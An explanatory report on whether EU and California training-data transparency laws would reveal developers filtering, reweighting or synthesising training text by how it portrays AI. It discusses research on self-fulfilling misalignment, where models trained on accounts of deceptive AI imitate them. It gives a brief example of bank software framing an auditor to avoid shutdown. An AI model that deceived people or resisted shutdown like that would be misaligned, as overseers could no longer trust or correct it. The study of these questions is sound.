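# Training-data transparency laws and whether they reveal how developers curate text about AI

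## What is portrayal curation, and what would a disclosure have to say to reveal it?

Training-data transparency laws in the European Union and California require AI developers to publish a description of the data they trained their models on. These summaries are among the few places where an outsider might look for signs of portrayal curation, which means choosing, removing, reweighting or writing training text according to how it depicts AI systems. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting text, and some of that text is about AI, including news reports, research papers, opinion columns and novels with robots. What a model learns from this text about how AI systems behave can affect its own behavior, so some developers adjust the text. Whether the summaries reveal these adjustments, and their direction and size, depends on what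 the laws require developers to disclose.

In the EU, the duty comes from Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can serve many different tasks. Developers fill in a template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025. They have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models already on the market before August 2025. In California, the duty comes from the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), which the governor approved on 28 September 2024. It gave developers until 1 January 2026 to post documentation on their websites, and it covers generative AI systems released on or after 1 January 2022.

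Lawmakers were mainly concerned with copyright, personal data and consumer information. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the interests of copyright holders first, then those of people whose personal data ended up in training sets and of consumers, and later those of researchers. The law firm Perkins Coie quotes the California law's aim of letting people compare competing systems and make up for the shortcomings of a particular one.

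### How developers assemble training text

Few developers describe this work in full, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of models, and the institute also releases the data.

They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages, and added academic papers, computer code, mathematics and Wikipedia. Crude rules came first. A blocklist took out spam and adult sites, other rules dropped pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a language detector kept only English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Then came deduplication, the removal of copies. Exact copies alone made up 67% of what remained, and once near-copies had gone too, 9.7 billion documents were left, about one in 26 of the original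 number. (Collections that somebody else has already cleaned shrink less. For *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a project on small models that run on a user's own device, deduplication cut 11.6% of the tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.)

The remaining text still ranges from textbooks to junk, so developers apply a quality filter. This is often a classifier, a small program that learns from examples how to score each document. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs on good examples, mostly explanations and chatbot conversations, and bad examples from a general web collection. "Quality" here therefore means resemblance to the text the team picked as good examples. A second classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics, such as politics or software development, and the team split each topic into 20 quality tiers. The team could then decide separately how much to use from each of the 480 bins.

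Those decisions make up the data mix, the share of training text that comes from each source or kind. To choose the mix, the Olmo team trained many tiny models, each on a different mix, and measured how well each one predicted the text of a set of test tasks. They then fitted a formula that predicts performance from the mix and searched for the mix with the best predicted average. That mix leaned heavily towards science and software. Within each topic they then used upsampling, which gives some documents more weight by repeating them or by adding more of their kind. One illustrative curve discards the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and repeats the top 5% seven times. Upsampling only works properly after deduplication, which makes repetition "a design choice, not an accident", according to *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model.

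Developers also use synthetic documents, which an AI model writes for this purpose, and may add them at different stages of training. Pretraining is the broad first stage, which used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Midtraining then uses a smaller, more carefully selected mixture. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the aim of this stage as improving targeted skills such as math and reasoning. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from sources the team labelled synthetic, mostly math problems, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning. Post-training, the final stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct solutions.

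### Three ways to change how the text depicts AI

All of these tools would work just as well on a document's stance, meaning its attitude to AI, as on its quality. Suppose a collection of a million documents includes 1,000 about AI. Of those, 600 show AI as dangerous and deceptive, 100 show it as safe and helpful, and 300 take no side. A developer wants the hostile and favourable documents to balance.

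The developer could filter the documents. For example, a classifier could find a short story in which a bank's software frames the auditor who is about to switch it off, and remove that story along with 499 others like it. That would leave 100 hostile documents and 100 favourable ones.

Upsampling reaches the same balance by repeating documents instead of removing them. The collection contains one copy of a magazine feature about a hospital program that alerts nurses to its own mistakes. The developer includes six copies in the training data, does the same with the other 99 favourable documents, and ends up with 600 favourable copies to match the 600 unfavourable documents.

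Or the developer could have a model write 500 new documents. One might be a local news item about a tax assistant that discovers it has miscalculated a refund and tells the customer. There would again be 600 documents on each side.

All three methods produce the same balance, but filtering leaves 500 documents about AI in the collection, while upsampling or writing new ones leaves 1,500. More importantly for disclosure, filtering or upsampling usually wouldn't change a list of the developer's sources, because the collection still draws on the same websites. Writing new documents adds an entry for synthetic text, though the documents about the tax assistant may share that entry with ten billion tokens of math problems.

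A topic filter removes text about AI whatever its attitude, so the invented developer would lose all 1,000 documents, including the hospital feature, and the model would learn little about AI. If the developer instead removed documents because of the stance they take, the model would still learn about AI, but from a tilted selection. Stance filtering could also extend beyond fiction, since the "AI villain data" that a developer could leave out includes research papers and news coverage as well as novels, according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

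Stance is also harder to detect, because the word "robot" appears in both friendly and hostile stories. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment techniques can serve censors, notes that keyword lists work well for removing particular facts or events. Filters built on trained models can remove abstract concepts or viewpoints. These take more skill to build, but better language models are making them easier to build. Real filters can select by both topic and stance. The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) caught some documents for a single term such as "RLHF" and others only when a word for an AI appeared together with a negative word. A topic filter can also change the balance of hostile and favourable documents by accident. In the invented collection, it would remove six hostile documents for every favourable one.

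Developers usually curate portrayals of AI for safety reasons. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people may do the same when it takes the role of an AI, a worry called self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues found such an effect in a controlled experiment, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had stories of well-behaved AIs written to offset the influence of science fiction. How much this helps is unsettled. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effect mostly disappeared in tests that did not resemble the training documents. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* plays down the influence of any single story but accepts that developers could clean their data if the problem proved real.

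Outsiders have reason to want to know how developers filter text about AI, because people ask these models about AI, including its dangers, and a filter that can remove a viewpoint can shape the answers. Researchers also cannot tell how closely public experiments match what the large companies do. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) expect that their methods do not accurately represent current practice at those companies, and they argue that more openness would help settle the question.

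### The four facts, and a scale for grading disclosures

To reveal portrayal curation, a disclosure has to state that the developer singled out text about AI, which stance the developer favoured, how much text this affected, and why the developer did it.

Singling out text about AI matters because ordinary filtering can change the portrayal of AI as a side effect. If a quality classifier gives fiction low scores, it removes many robot novels along with sea stories and romances, but the developer hasn't selected text by how it depicts AI. For a pure topic filter, the right answer to which stance is favoured is "none", though a reader would still want to know what mixture of stances the filter removed.

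The amount of curated text is hard to interpret without knowing the training stage it was used in and that stage's total. A billion tokens of new stories would be less than 0.02% of Olmo 3's pretraining but 1% of its midtraining. Text used late in training can also outweigh a much larger amount used earlier. Baines and colleagues midtrained a model on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of dispatching decisions. When every example was consistent with both the charter and profit-seeking, the model followed the charter in 90% of test cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the examples favoured profit instead, it followed the charter in only 13%. A developer who reported only the 190 million tokens would give readers a poor idea of what the model had learned to do.

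A disclosure should state why developers removed text, because they can remove the same text for different reasons. Developers routinely delete training documents that overlap with test questions, so that the model cannot score well from memory; for *MobileLLM-R2* this removed 2.3 million documents. If the tests were about how AI systems behave, this step would remove text about AI even if the developer had no wish to improve AI's image.

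We can then grade disclosures by how many of these facts they include and whether anyone can verify them. The wording in the right-hand column is invented.

| Grade | What a reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing about how the developer selected, weighted or wrote text | "We trained on public web pages and licensed books." |
| Compatible with curation | The developer filtered, reweighted or wrote text, possibly because of how it depicts AI | "We filtered web pages for quality and safety and added synthetic documents." |
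| Text about AI singled out | The developer treated text about AI differently from other text | "We removed some web pages that discuss AI systems." |
| Direction and amount | Which stance the developer favoured, and how much text this affected | "We removed pages that show AI systems deceiving people, 0.2% of pretraining tokens." |
| Checkable | Enough to test the statement | The same sentence, with the filter's code and a list of the pages it removed |

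The purpose has no separate grade because a developer can state one at any level and outsiders can rarely test it. A disclosure that gives only the direction or only the amount is still graded "text about AI singled out".

"Compatible with curation" is the easiest grade to overrate. A sentence about quality filters and synthetic documents is evidence of portrayal curation only to the extent that a developer who curates is more likely to write it than one who does not, and filtering for quality is standard practice. The example in the table would also be true of the work by Ettinger and colleagues, though the steps they describe aim at math, code, reasoning and general knowledge.

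An exact percentage can still be wrong, so outsiders need more than detail to check a disclosure. The Olmo 3 release, for example, includes the training mix, the larger pool of cleaned text behind it and the code. An outsider with enough computing power could classify the documents about AI in both the mix and the pool and compare their stances. But the pool has already been through the first filters, and to check those the outsider would have to go back to Common Crawl and run the code again. A release like this could also expose curation that the developer never mentioned. In that case the disclosure would need two grades, "silent" for its wording and "checkable" for its data.

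## What does the EU summary ask for, and which of its fields could show curation?

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to Recital 107, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's aims, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main data collections and describing other sources in a narrative. The recital also requires due regard for trade secrets.

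A developer could meet that standard by thoroughly describing where its text came from, without saying which documents it kept. Whether the summaries show curation therefore depends almost entirely on the template, which is the sole guidance for providing them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Who has to file, and by when

The duty to provide a summary covers every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Open-source developers must provide one too, although the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, exempts most of them from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from informing companies that build on the model. A company that modifies somebody else's model heavily enough to count as the developer of the result reports only the data it used for the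 modification, and names the original model.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began. Three weeks later, it sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began. For these models, they may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they state and justify each gap.

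The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a fine of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The AI Office checks whether developers have filled in the template correctly, but it does not check the training data work by work. A developer therefore risks a fine for a false answer, but not for omitting information the template doesn't cover.

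Developers also have to update a summary if they train a released model on more data that would change the summary's content. Updates are due every six months, or sooner if the change is "materially significant". WilmerHale's law-firm commentary, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, points out that nobody has defined how much extra training triggers an update. The threshold may not matter much for portrayal curation, because a developer that has already reported using synthetic text and named the model that writes it could add a billion tokens of stories about honest AI systems from the same model without changing any mandatory answer, unless the total crossed into a higher size range.

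### Size and types of content

A fair way to test the template is to imagine a developer who answers every mandatory question honestly and volunteers nothing.

In field 1.3, the developer picks one of three sizes for its training text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Olmo 3, which was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, falls in that range, but so would a model trained on a five-thousandth as much text. The figure is a total for all sources, and under paragraph 22 of the explanatory notice, developers don't have to disclose the exact mix. That omission is enough to hide upsampling, which works entirely by changing the mix.

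Alongside the size of the data, the developer gives a general description of the types of content. The Commission's examples include fiction and non-fiction, scientific text, press publications, social media comments and source code. Text about AI appears in all of these, so a developer who removed every hostile document about AI would still have novels, papers and news articles, and would describe them in the same words. Another field covers other characteristics of the data, such as regional or demographic ones, where the information is readily available and relevant. A developer could report there that its data favours portrayals of friendly AI systems, though none of the examples suggest doing so.

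Explaining why content was included may even count against a developer. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) broke the template into 242 questions for scoring summaries. One is whether the developer described only the types of content and not the goals for including it. A developer who wrote "fiction, including stories of honest AI systems, which we added to make the model more honest" would reveal three of the four facts and lose marks for clarity. The scoring has no legal force, but it was designed for regulators as well as developers and is a reasonable guide to how a careful reader understands the form.

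### Public datasets

Field 2.1 comes closest to requiring information about curation. It covers datasets that somebody else compiled and offers for free download, and the Commission expressly includes copies of Common Crawl. Developers have to name and link to each "large" dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind (text, images and so on) used to train the model. They measure this share after filtering and may not split a dataset to get under the threshold.

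For a large model, three percent is a lot of text. If a developer took 5.9 trillion tokens from public datasets, the threshold would be 177 billion, which is more than Olmo 3's whole midtraining mixture. A public collection of a billion tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems would fall far below it, even if the developer saved the stories for late in training, when they can have the most influence. Developers write only a general description of these smaller datasets. The suggested details include the language, the dates and whether the data are personal, copyrighted or machine-generated, but not the subject of the text.

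The same threshold could reveal more when a company modifies an existing model, because the company reports only the data used for the modification. If it used 10 billion tokens of public text, the billion tokens of stories would be 10% of the total. The company would have to name the collection and link to it, so anyone could read the stories.

Filtering is harder to see because, under the introduction to part 2 of the template, developers don't have to list a filtered or pre-processed collection as a separate dataset. Listing every version would be impractical, since one web collection may pass through dozens of filters. But the rule means that the invented developer from the previous section could remove its 500 hostile documents without changing its list of datasets.

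The remaining candidate is one sentence in the instructions for large datasets. A developer who used only part of such a dataset must "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". This is the only mandatory question in the template about how developers choose among documents they already have. A developer might ordinarily answer that it kept English pages with high quality scores and removed unsafe material. That answer counts as "compatible with curation" on the scale for grading disclosures, because removing "unsafe" material could include filtering by stance, though it usually doesn't.

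The sentence does not cover upsampling, because a developer who includes the whole collection and repeats the 100 favourable documents six times hasn't selected only part of it. The sentence also applies only to large datasets, so a developer could select documents from a smaller one without explaining how.

### Licensed, scraped and user data

For text under a commercial licence (field 2.2.1), developers report that they have a licence and what kind of material it covers. For a deal with a book publisher, the full answer would be "yes" and "text". The European Commission justifies this in paragraph 19 by noting that the rights holders are parties to the agreements. The public still doesn't know what was licensed, and even the publisher may not know which novels the developer used. For other private datasets (2.2.2), developers name those that are already publicly known and describe the rest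 in general terms.

Developers must give more detail about text they scraped themselves (2.3). They name their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and explain what these are for and how they behave. They describe the kinds of websites and content they scraped. They also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

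A list like that could contain thousands of names, but readers could not tell from it why a particular site is missing. If a large forum about the dangers of AI were absent, the developer may have blocked it because of its stance. The forum may also have refused crawlers, been too small for the top 10%, or reached the developer through Common Crawl, which belongs in field 2.1. Its absence would be stronger evidence of curation if it had been on the list for the developer's previous model, though readers would still have to guess the reason.

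A domain's presence on the list is no more informative. If a developer scraped 50,000 pages from a news site and discarded the 400 that showed AI as dangerous, the site would still be listed. Its rank might not change either, because sites are ranked by the size of the content scraped, not by how much was kept after filtering. WilmerHale notes that "size" could mean file size, tokens or something else. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used protected works from an unlisted domain. This is voluntary, and the answer wouldn't show which of the site's pages they kept.

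For user data (2.4), developers report whether they trained on people's conversations with the model and which of their other services, if any, they took data from. Conversations with a chatbot contain a lot of text about AI, including what the chatbot said about itself. A developer could keep the exchanges in which the chatbot seemed trustworthy, drop those in which it threatened someone, and still give the same answers as a developer that kept them all.

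### Synthetic documents and other sources

Of the ways to curate, writing new documents leaves the clearest entry on the form, but the entry contains almost nothing about the documents. In field 2.5, developers report whether they or someone working for them created synthetic data for the model, and what type of data it is, such as text or images. They name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it. For other models, including their own unreleased ones, they give some information, which may include a general description of those models' training data.

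These fields concern where synthetic text comes from. They help a rights holder notice, for instance, that a model learned from the outputs of another model that had trained on copyrighted books. They don't show what the documents are about, so the invented developer who had a model write 500 documents about AI would answer "yes", "text" and the model's name, and so would a developer who generated only math problems.

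Developers can also leave out AI models that only clean or enrich data, for example by writing captions for images. A classifier that sorts documents by their attitude to AI would presumably count as cleaning, so a developer need not mention it here. It is less clear whether a developer must report a model that rewrites the ending of a robot novel so that the robot confesses, because this modifies an existing document but also produces new training text.

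Field 2.6 covers data not covered by the other fields, such as digitised books, datasets that people labelled for the developer, and human feedback. Developers have to provide a narrative description of the sources and the data. If a developer hired novelists to write 500 stories about trustworthy AI systems, it would have to describe the stories in some way, and "short stories about AI" would be a natural description. But if a model wrote the same stories, the developer would only have to name the model. The developer could also avoid describing the novelists' stories if the contract counted as a commercial licence under field 2.2.1.

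### Removed content and optional comments

Part 3 of the template covers data processing. Field 3.1 covers how developers respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. Field 3.2 covers the removal of illegal content, using tools such as blacklists, keywords and classifiers. A developer would use the same tools to filter text by its stance on AI, but the field does not cover the removal of legal text, such as a novel about a murderous computer. The instructions also exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". This seems to exclude filters meant to improve a model's behavior too, since they are selection practices and the Commission gives capability only as an example.

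Blankvoort and colleagues read the exclusion strictly. One of their questions is whether the developer kept information about data selection out of field 3.2, so describing a stance-based filter there would lower the developer's score.

Most fields also have an optional box for additional comments, and in field 3.3 the Commission encourages developers to add information about data processing that matters for people's rights under EU law. A developer could publish its filter's code and a list of removed pages there, which would earn the top grade. But doing so would add little to its score under the system used by Blankvoort and colleagues, which gives each question about field 3.3 a weight of 1 and each question about the list of scraped domains a weight of 25.

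### What the Commission chose to protect

These gaps are at least partly deliberate. In paragraph 18 of the notice, the European Commission describes the template as the result of a "careful balancing exercise" between transparency and confidentiality. It meant to keep confidential, among other things, "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". "Curate" here means all selection and preparation of data, so the protection is broad enough to include curation based on how text depicts AI, though nothing suggests that the Commission was thinking of this.

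Under paragraph 30, a developer may publish one summary for several models if the contents of their summaries would be identical. Suppose one team at a company trains a model on the invented collection as it stands, and another team trains a model on the same collection but repeats the favourable documents six times. The two models might describe AI quite differently, but every mandatory answer would be the same, so the company could cover both with a single summary.

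### Does the selection question already cover stance?

Field 2.1 can reasonably be read as already requiring developers to disclose stance-based filtering. A developer who discarded hostile documents about AI from Common Crawl used only part of the dataset, and so must give its general approach to selecting that part. Paragraph 25 of the notice requires developers to answer in good faith and in an "accurate and comprehensive manner".

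The Commission's aims support this reading. It writes in paragraph 11 that transparency can help academic institutions evaluate a model's limitations and the potential harms associated with its data, which is what someone studying self-fulfilling misalignment wants to do. Paragraph 13 extends the summary to all stages of training and specifically mentions alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. A developer therefore can't treat text meant to shape behavior as outside the summary's scope. On this view, a developer that filtered for both quality and stance gives an incomplete answer if it discloses only the quality filtering.

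The argument succeeds for some developers. Paragraph 18 protects the *precise* manner of curation, and saying that the developer removed stories about deceptive AI systems is not very precise. The exclusion in field 3.2 isn't an obstacle either, because it only limits what belongs in the field on illegal content. A developer that chose most of its documents for how they portray AI would find it hard to leave that out of the "general approach" in good faith.

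But a realistic filter would probably be much smaller. The invented one removed 500 documents out of a million, or 0.05%, while ordinary filtering and deduplication removed about 96% of the documents that Olmo 3 started with. A developer who summarizes a process like that in two sentences could leave out a tiny filter near the end and still have described the general approach. Paragraph 18 also suggests this, since the Commission requires more specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law meaningfully. Researchers can invoke the freedom of science, as novelists can invoke copyright, but paragraph 11 only describes what transparency "may" make easier, and no field in the template requires information specifically for researchers.

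Paragraph 13 determines only which data a summary must cover. What developers must report about that data depends on the individual fields. The introduction to field 2.5 mentions alignment as a use of synthetic data, so the Commission knew that developers use such data to shape behavior. It still required only information about the models that generate the data.

Blankvoort and colleagues score answers to the selection question on whether the developer has given its approach and whether a reader can understand it, each with a weight of 20. "We kept English pages with high quality scores" would pass both tests. The AI Office could read the question more strictly, and the EU's Court of Justice could review any resulting fine. Even a strict reading would produce only a description of the developer's general approach. That description might show that the developer singled out text about AI, which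 stance it removed and perhaps why, but not how much text this affected. The question would still not cover upsampling or synthetic documents.

The table grades each field for a developer who answers honestly and adds nothing voluntary.

| Field | What the developer must report | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Size and types of content | One of three size ranges and a general description | Silent |
| 2.1 Large public datasets | Name, link and general approach to selecting parts | Compatible with curation; text about AI singled out if portrayal was a main criterion |
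| 2.1 Smaller public datasets | General description | Silent |
| 2.2 Licensed and other private data | Whether there is a licence and for what kind of material; names of publicly known private datasets, general description of others | Silent |
| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawlers, kinds of websites and top 10% of domains by size | Silent |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services | Silent |
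| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it, and which models generated it | Compatible with curation |
| 2.6 Other sources | Narrative description of the sources and the data | Compatible with curation; text about AI singled out if the description gives the subject |
| 3.1 Copyright opt-outs | Measures to respect them | Silent |
| 3.2 Illegal content | Measures to remove it, excluding data selection practices | Silent |
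| 3.3 Other information | Nothing | Silent, though a volunteer could reach any grade |

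## What does California's AB 2013 ask for, and does it reach further?

AB 2013 requires developers to state why they cleaned or modified their data, which no field of the EU template requires. If a developer removed documents hostile to AI and stated its reason frankly, readers would have most of the information they need to see that it had curated how its data portrays AI. But the law doesn't define how specific the reason must be, and legislators cut much of the detail that earlier versions of the bill required.

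### Who has to publish, and when

AB 2013 defines a developer as any person, company or public agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for members of the public. It covers free and paid systems released since 2022 that generate text, images, video or audio. Since the first deadline in January 2026, developers have had to post documentation of their training data before each new release and before any update that materially changes how a system works or performs. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) points out that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for models that anyone can download.

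The law exempts three kinds of systems: those whose sole purpose is security and integrity (such as detecting security incidents and fraud), those whose sole purpose is operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to a federal entity. It also excludes systems that a company builds only for its affiliates or for a hospital's medical staff, but none of these exceptions covers an ordinary chatbot.

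AB 2013 defines "training" to include testing, validating and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). So the documentation has to cover the text developers use late in the process to shape a model's behavior, and the questions they use to test whether it deceives people.

The law is less clear about companies that fine-tune another company's model. According to the analysis Assembly members received before their final vote, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), only the original developer has to disclose. But the enacted definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, so the lawyers Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, tell companies that fine-tune models that the law can apply to them. If they are right, a company that fine-tuned a model mainly on stories about trustworthy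 AI systems would have to document a small dataset in which the stories would be hard to overlook.

### The twelve topics

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering at least twelve topics. The table gives each topic two grades on the scale used for the EU form. The middle column shows the grade if the developer gives the most general answer that is still true, and the right-hand column shows the grade if the developer answers as specifically as the wording could reasonably require.

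| Topic in AB 2013 | General answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Silent | Silent |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Silent | Text about AI singled out, if the developer describes a collection about AI separately |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | Silent | Silent |
| 4. Types of data points: the labels used or, without labels, general characteristics | Silent | Text about AI singled out, if the labels record stance |
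| 5. Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Silent | Silent |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Silent | Silent |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Silent | Silent |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Silent | Silent |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the datasets, and for what purpose | Compatible with curation | Text about AI singled out, with the stance and the purpose |
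| 10. When the data were collected | Silent | Silent |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | Silent | Silent |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data generation; the reason is optional | Compatible with curation | Compatible with curation |

Nothing in the right-hand column reaches "direction and amount", because the only figure is the number of data points, and developers choose their own ranges for it. The law also doesn't define a data point. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that this is one of the complaints in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. One developer might count documents and another tokens. Either could report a single total for everything, so readers couldn't work out how much of it was about AI.

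The topic on labels could reveal that a developer filters text by its stance towards AI. Suppose a developer pays people to mark 10,000 web pages as hostile, favourable or neutral towards AI, and uses the marked pages to train its filter. The law requires the summary to give the types of labels used in any labelled dataset, which here would be the three stances. The summary covers datasets used "in the development of" the system, and this arguably includes building a filter for its training text, though the developer could object that the pages trained only the filter, not the chatbot. A developer whose filter relied on a list of keywords would have no labels to report.

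A developer can more easily explain how the datasets further the system's purpose without revealing anything. It could write that its data teach the model language, facts and reasoning, which is true of nearly all training text. A developer that had collected stories about well-behaved AI systems could add that these teach the model to behave honestly. But the law requires a description for "the datasets", not for each one, so a single sentence can cover the stories along with everything else.

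### Synthetic documents

Developers must report whether they used synthetic data generation, and they "may" describe why they needed it. The invented developer that had a model write 500 favourable documents about AI would therefore only have to answer "yes". It wouldn't have to name the model, which the EU requires.

Under a literal reading of the law, a developer might not have to answer "yes" at all. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Turning 100 real stories about AI into 500 variations plainly fits that definition. Telling a model to write about a tax assistant that admits its mistakes may not, unless the instruction itself counts as seed data. This ambiguity makes little difference to a developer that also generates math problems from existing ones, since it has to answer "yes" anyway.

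The definition reflects what legislators thought synthetic data was for. Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, spoke of synthetic data that "fill gaps in data sources". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) likewise describes it as an imitation of real data, useful where the real data are scarce, sensitive or biased. The committee did warn that badly designed synthetic data can introduce biases. It doesn't seem to have considered text that a developer writes because it differs from the real data, such as stories about honest AI systems meant to offset stories about hostile ones.

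The developer might have to explain why it generated the 500 documents, despite the word "may". Once a model has written them, they are a dataset like any other, and the developer has to explain how its datasets further the system's purpose. But the developer could reply that the Legislature made the reason for synthetic data optional, and that a general requirement shouldn't make it compulsory.

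### What earlier versions would have revealed

Irwin introduced a short bill on 31 January 2024 that required a description of each dataset but contained nothing about cleaning. Her expanded version of 22 April would have required developers to disclose the number of data points in each dataset, sample values, and a description of any cleaning or modification and its purpose. If they had merged one dataset into another, they would have had to disclose the same details for the originals.

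That version would have required the invented developer to disclose much of its work. The developer would have had to give the 500 synthetic documents their own entry, stating their number and how they contributed to the system's purpose, and including a sample, presumably one of the documents. Merging them with ten billion tokens of math problems would not have removed this requirement. The developer would also have had to describe how and why it filtered out the hostile documents. Readers would have learned which stance the developer favoured and, at least for the synthetic documents, how much text was involved.

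The wording lasted ten days, until the bill was amended on 2 May. The Assembly committee worried that the answers together might let competitors infer exactly what data a developer used, even if no single answer was a trade secret. It proposed requiring a high-level summary of all the datasets instead of a description of each, and the amendment made that change. Business groups wanted more protection. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the selection of data for a particular model "is itself proprietary", according to San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate*. The European Commission protected much the same information by keeping the precise manner of curation confidential.

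In June 2024, Irwin dropped the bill's rule on merged datasets and allowed ranges in place of exact numbers. The version analyzed that month in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) still required sample values and a description of any cleaning. Amendments on 19 August replaced the sample values with a description of the types of data points, and required developers to disclose only "whether there was" any cleaning. The Senate's analyst wrote that the amendments "relax the documentation requirements on developers".

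Opposition shrank as lawmakers cut the bill back. The Assembly passed it 56 to 8 in May and approved the final version 75 to 0. Eleven business associations were on record against it in June, and three were on the Senate's list by late August. Lighter paperwork was not the only reason groups dropped their opposition. The August amendments also narrowed the bill from all AI to generative AI, which was probably what mattered to the insurers and bankers.

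### How specific does the stated purpose have to be?

The surviving provision requires developers to report "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets", including the intended purpose of those efforts in relation to the AI system. Readers will learn almost nothing from the first part, since practically every developer removes spam and duplicates and will answer "yes". Whether the law can expose portrayal curation therefore depends on the purpose requirement.

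On a strong reading, a developer that removes hostile portrayals of AI must disclose this and explain why. The Legislature made stating a purpose optional for synthetic data but mandatory here, so it knew how to make the choice. The words "any" and "other modification" are broad enough to cover a filter that removes 500 documents out of a million, and probably upsampling too, since repeating documents changes the dataset. The developer must also relate the purpose to the AI system, which means giving the intended effect on the model, such as "to make the model less likely to imitate deceptive AI characters". "To remove unsuitable pages" would not be enough, because it only describes what happened to the data.

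The legislative history also supports this reading. Irwin argued that consumer confidence had to start with the foundations, and "for AI that is the selection of training ...". The Assembly committee hoped Californians would make informed decisions about the AI they buy, and the Senate committee expected transparency to help people identify biases and problematic outputs. One of the law's aims was to let people compare competing systems, which they cannot do if every developer may answer "to improve quality and safety".

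On the weak reading, "to improve quality and safety" is a complete answer. It is also true, because developers who filter text about AI by its stance usually do it for safety. All twelve topics are parts of a high-level summary, and the Legislature deleted a requirement to describe data cleaning. If developers had to state their purpose precisely enough for readers to tell which text they had removed, that requirement would partly return.

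Lawyers and even the law's defenders tend to read AB 2013 as asking for little. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the statute doesn't specify how detailed a high-level summary must be. The law firm Goodwin regards how companies clean and process data as part of their "secret recipe", and observes in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that the first companies to file kept every answer at a high level. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), a privacy group, leaves the purpose out of its summary, describing the law as asking only what kinds of data went into a model and where they came from.

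The strong reading better explains why the words are in the law. Legislators deleted the requirement to describe the cleaning but kept the requirement to state its purpose, so they must have expected the purpose to tell readers something. A developer can also state an informative purpose without exposing a trade secret. The sentence about deceptive AI characters doesn't identify the filter, the websites or the number of documents, so a competitor could do little with it. Yet developers can probably rely on the weak reading for now, because a general answer isn't false, no official guidance rules it out, and the state has stressed in court that the law calls only for high-level descriptions. Even under the strong reading, this topic would give a regulator no basis for demanding that developers disclose how much text they removed.

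### Who would enforce it?

AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no enforcer. The Assembly committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state sue businesses for unlawful practices, including breaches of other laws. LawAI thinks enforcement would probably be at the Attorney General's discretion. The Chamber of Commerce asked for a clause ruling out private lawsuits, but the committee saw no need for one, and the final text neither authorizes nor bars such lawsuits.

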